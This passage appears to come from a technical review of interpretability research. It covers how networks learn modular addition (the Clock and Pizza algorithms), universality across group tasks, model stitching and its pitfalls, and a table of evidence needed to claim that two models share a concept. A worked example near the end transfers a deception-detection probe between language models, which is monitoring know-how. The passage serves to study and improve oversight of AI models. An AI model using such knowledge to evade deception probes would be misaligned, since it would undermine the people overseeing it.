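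Which algorithm a network learns probably depends on which operations are easy for it. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza requires only absolute values, which two relu units can compute because |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). When the researchers blended fixed and ordinary attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

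These comparisons leave out most of the networks. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues leave the algorithms of these networks for future work. Although all five of Nanda and colleagues' runs produced circles, not all networks that learn modular addition do.

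### Combining shuffles instead of numbers

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where doing two shuffles in a row has the same effect as a single shuffle from the set. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on several groups to find out whether the networks would all learn the same algorithm.

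They propose that the networks use a *representation*, which in mathematics assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). This score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and each frequency is a separate representation, so the algorithm Nanda and colleagues found is a special case.

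The main network for shuffles used two of the six nontrivial representations. Those two explained 85% of the variance in its outputs, and keeping only that part of the outputs reduced the test loss by 70%.

Chughtai and colleagues report that networks learned this algorithm consistently across groups and architectures. However, networks trained from different seeds learned different representations, and varied in how many they learned and in what order. These results support what they call *weak universality*, in which models follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily, but not *strong universality*, in which similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits.

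Researchers disagree even about the common algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found circuits based on *cosets* rather than matrix multiplication. For the numbers 0 to 5, the sets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets, each containing the numbers with the same remainder after division by 3. Two careful analyses of the same kind of network can therefore disagree about its algorithm, so two networks may appear to differ only because different people interpreted them.

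### Are the two algorithms really different?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact version identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows down the answer less precisely, because a neuron is active for a range of answers that are close together on its frequency's circle. Combining several frequencies makes one answer stand out clearly.

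This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with trainable embeddings followed that pattern closely. McCracken and colleagues also relabelled the inputs so that every neuron had frequency 1, much like multiplying by 7 above. Afterwards, example neurons from different architectures looked alike.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that Clock and Pizza networks have the same internal geometry. They start from the finding that each first-layer neuron, before its nonlinearity, computes roughly

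cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the layer depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, so its activations form a flat disc. This is the Pizza's midpoint, doubled. If φ and ψ are independent, the activations form the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions.

The researchers compared hundreds of trained networks and found that φ and ψ usually matched with both fixed and ordinary attention. They also examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one with fixed attention and one with ordinary attention. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance among the neurons of one frequency. Doughnuts appeared in a different architecture, which received the two embeddings side by side instead of adding or mixing them.

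The evidence for a common shape in the first layer is strong. The difference between the two attention types was statistically significant, but only about a fifth to a quarter as large as the difference between either type and a simpler network without attention. Models that share a shape in one layer can still compute differently overall, and Zhong and colleagues' two models differed in how their outputs depended on a − b.

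Much of the dispute is about how much detail "the same algorithm" should include. All the circular networks find a sum by combining information from several circles, but their frequencies vary with the seed and their outputs vary with the architecture. A more abstract description applies to more networks but is less useful for finding a particular circuit in a new one.

### Model stitching

In large models, nobody can yet work out the whole algorithm, so researchers need a test that doesn't require it. *Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's activations. *Model Stitching* credits the method to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. A researcher takes the first k layers of network A and the remaining layers of network B, freezes both, and trains a small layer S between them. For an input x, the combined network computes

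B_{>k}(S(A_{≤k}(x))).

If S is a linear layer and the combined network performs nearly as well as B, then a linear map can turn A's activations into ones that B's later layers can use. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues joined independently trained networks this way, with surprisingly little loss of performance.

The result depends on what S is trained to match. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares several objectives. Training S to produce the correct labels, or to reproduce B's outputs, can overstate the similarity, because S may exploit quirks of B's later layers. Training S to reproduce B's activations at the join, as a ridge map does, can understate it, because this penalizes errors in directions that don't affect B's later layers. The paper proposes matching B's activations in every layer from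 the join to the one before the output.

Stitching has an advantage over similarity scores such as CKA because it measures whether the activations still work. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites studies in which such scores missed changes that strongly affected predictions and registered differences that had no effect on them.

### How stitching can mislead

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show that stitching can succeed between networks that represent very different information. They stitched together image classifiers with very different biases. They also stitched models trained on other tasks and other types of data into classifiers trained on ImageNet or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Stitching even succeeded when they replaced the first network's activations with clustered random noise.

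Suppose that in some dataset every 0 is red and every 1 is green. Network A recognises digits only by colour and represents red as +1 and green as −1. Network B recognises them only by shape and represents a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1. Stitching A to B with a layer S that changes nothing works perfectly on this dataset. But if we give the stitched network a green 0, it answers 1, while B alone answers 0. The stitching worked because colour and shape both predict the label in this dataset, even though the two networks represent different features.

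The result for noise has a similar explanation if each cluster corresponds to one class. In a space with at least nine dimensions, one linear map with an offset can usually move the centres of ten clusters to any ten points. S can therefore send each cluster to a place that B's later layers assign to that class, even though the noise contains no information about the images except their labels.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that ordinary stitching fails here because it doesn't test what each model ignores. In the example above, A ignores shape and B ignores colour. A researcher can detect this by changing only a digit's colour and checking whether the stitched network still behaves like B. More generally, the test inputs should separate properties that usually occur together.

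The stitching layer may also perform some of the computation. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring how much by stitching from a randomly initialized network. If that network's activations work nearly as well as A's, successful stitching is weak evidence of what A learned.

### What evidence each claim needs

The table applies these lessons to the four claims about place. In each row, A is the model where a researcher found the concept and B is the new model.

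| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same raw coordinates | A's probe and steering vector work in B unchanged | They do no better in B than random directions | Random directions with equal side effects; several seeds |
| 2. Same place after removing symmetries | An alignment made only of exact symmetries carries the direction or circuit to one that works in B | The best alignment found does no better than a random symmetry | The same search on a model with untrained layers; several seeds |
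| 3. Same place under a fitted linear map | A map fitted on neutral anchors carries over this concept and others that played no part in the fit | The moved directions do no better than those from a shuffled map | Shuffled pairs; held-out concepts; several seeds |
| 4. Same relations among concepts | The concept has similar neighbours and distances in both models, on inputs that vary mainly in that concept | The agreement is no higher than for shuffled items | Shuffled pairs; a model with untrained layers |

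A negative result counts against a claim only if B's own direction, found with labelled examples, works on the same test. Otherwise B may not represent the concept at all, or the test may be too weak to detect it. For claims 2 and 3, a failure may also come from a poor search or too few anchors.

Shuffled pairs and random directions show how much agreement to expect by chance. Untrained layers show how much of the agreement comes from the architecture or from parts that stayed trained. Testing the map on held-out concepts shows whether it works beyond its anchors, and repeating the comparison with several seeds shows whether the match was luck.

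None of these rows establishes that two models share a function. The colour and shape networks, for example, would pass a test of claim 3 on their original dataset. Two of Nanda and colleagues' networks could also fail all four tests and still use the same algorithm.

### A worked judgement

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has a probe for deception in model A and moves it to model B with a map fitted on neutral text. B's own probe, trained on labelled examples, has an AUROC of 0.90. The moved probe scores 0.84, and a probe moved with a shuffled map scores 0.55. Since chance is 0.50, the shares retained are

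(0.84 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 85% for the real map, and

(0.55 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 12.5% for the shuffled map.

If the test set has 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts, the standard errors are about 0.03 for the moved probe and 0.04 for the shuffled one, so the gap between 0.84 and 0.55 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researcher should still repeat the shuffle many times, because a single shuffled map could score unusually low. If the gap holds across those repeats, the result would be good evidence for claim 3, but only for reading deception from texts like these.

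The first missing test is an intervention, because a probe can read a concept from a direction that has no effect on the output. The researcher should also map A's steering vector into B's activation space, add it to B's activations, and compare the effect with that of B's own steering vector, a vector moved with the shuffled map, and random directions with the same side effects. A well-fitting map is no substitute for this test. Armstrong and colleagues replaced activations in one model with mapped activations from another, and found almost no correlation (about −0.07) between how well the map fitted and how many wrong answers the replacement corrected.

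The researcher also needs a second seed. In modular addition, the main run and seed 4 both used frequency 42. Someone who compared only those two might have concluded that every network has a frequency-42 circle, but none of the other three runs used it. For deception, the ideal test is to retrain B with a new seed and repeat the whole procedure. If retraining is too expensive, other existing models are a reasonable substitute, although a failure would be harder to interpret because more than the seed would differ.

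Finally, the map may have carried over related concepts along with deception. For example, deceptive texts may also be more hostile. To check for this, the researcher can apply the moved probe to honest texts, half of which are hostile. If it separates the hostile texts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.75, while B's own probe scores 0.52, the moved probe is partly a hostility detector. The researcher can then run the original probe on the same texts in A to help locate the problem. If it also scores about 0.75, the problem was already in the original probe, but if it scores about 0.52, the map probably introduced it.

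Steering needs the same check, because a push towards deception could also make the model more hostile. Murphy and Brostow found a similar side effect in image classifiers, where their moved word vectors also promoted closely related classes. The researcher should therefore measure how much the moved vector changes hostility, and compare this with the change caused by B's own vector when its strength is set to have the same effect on deception.
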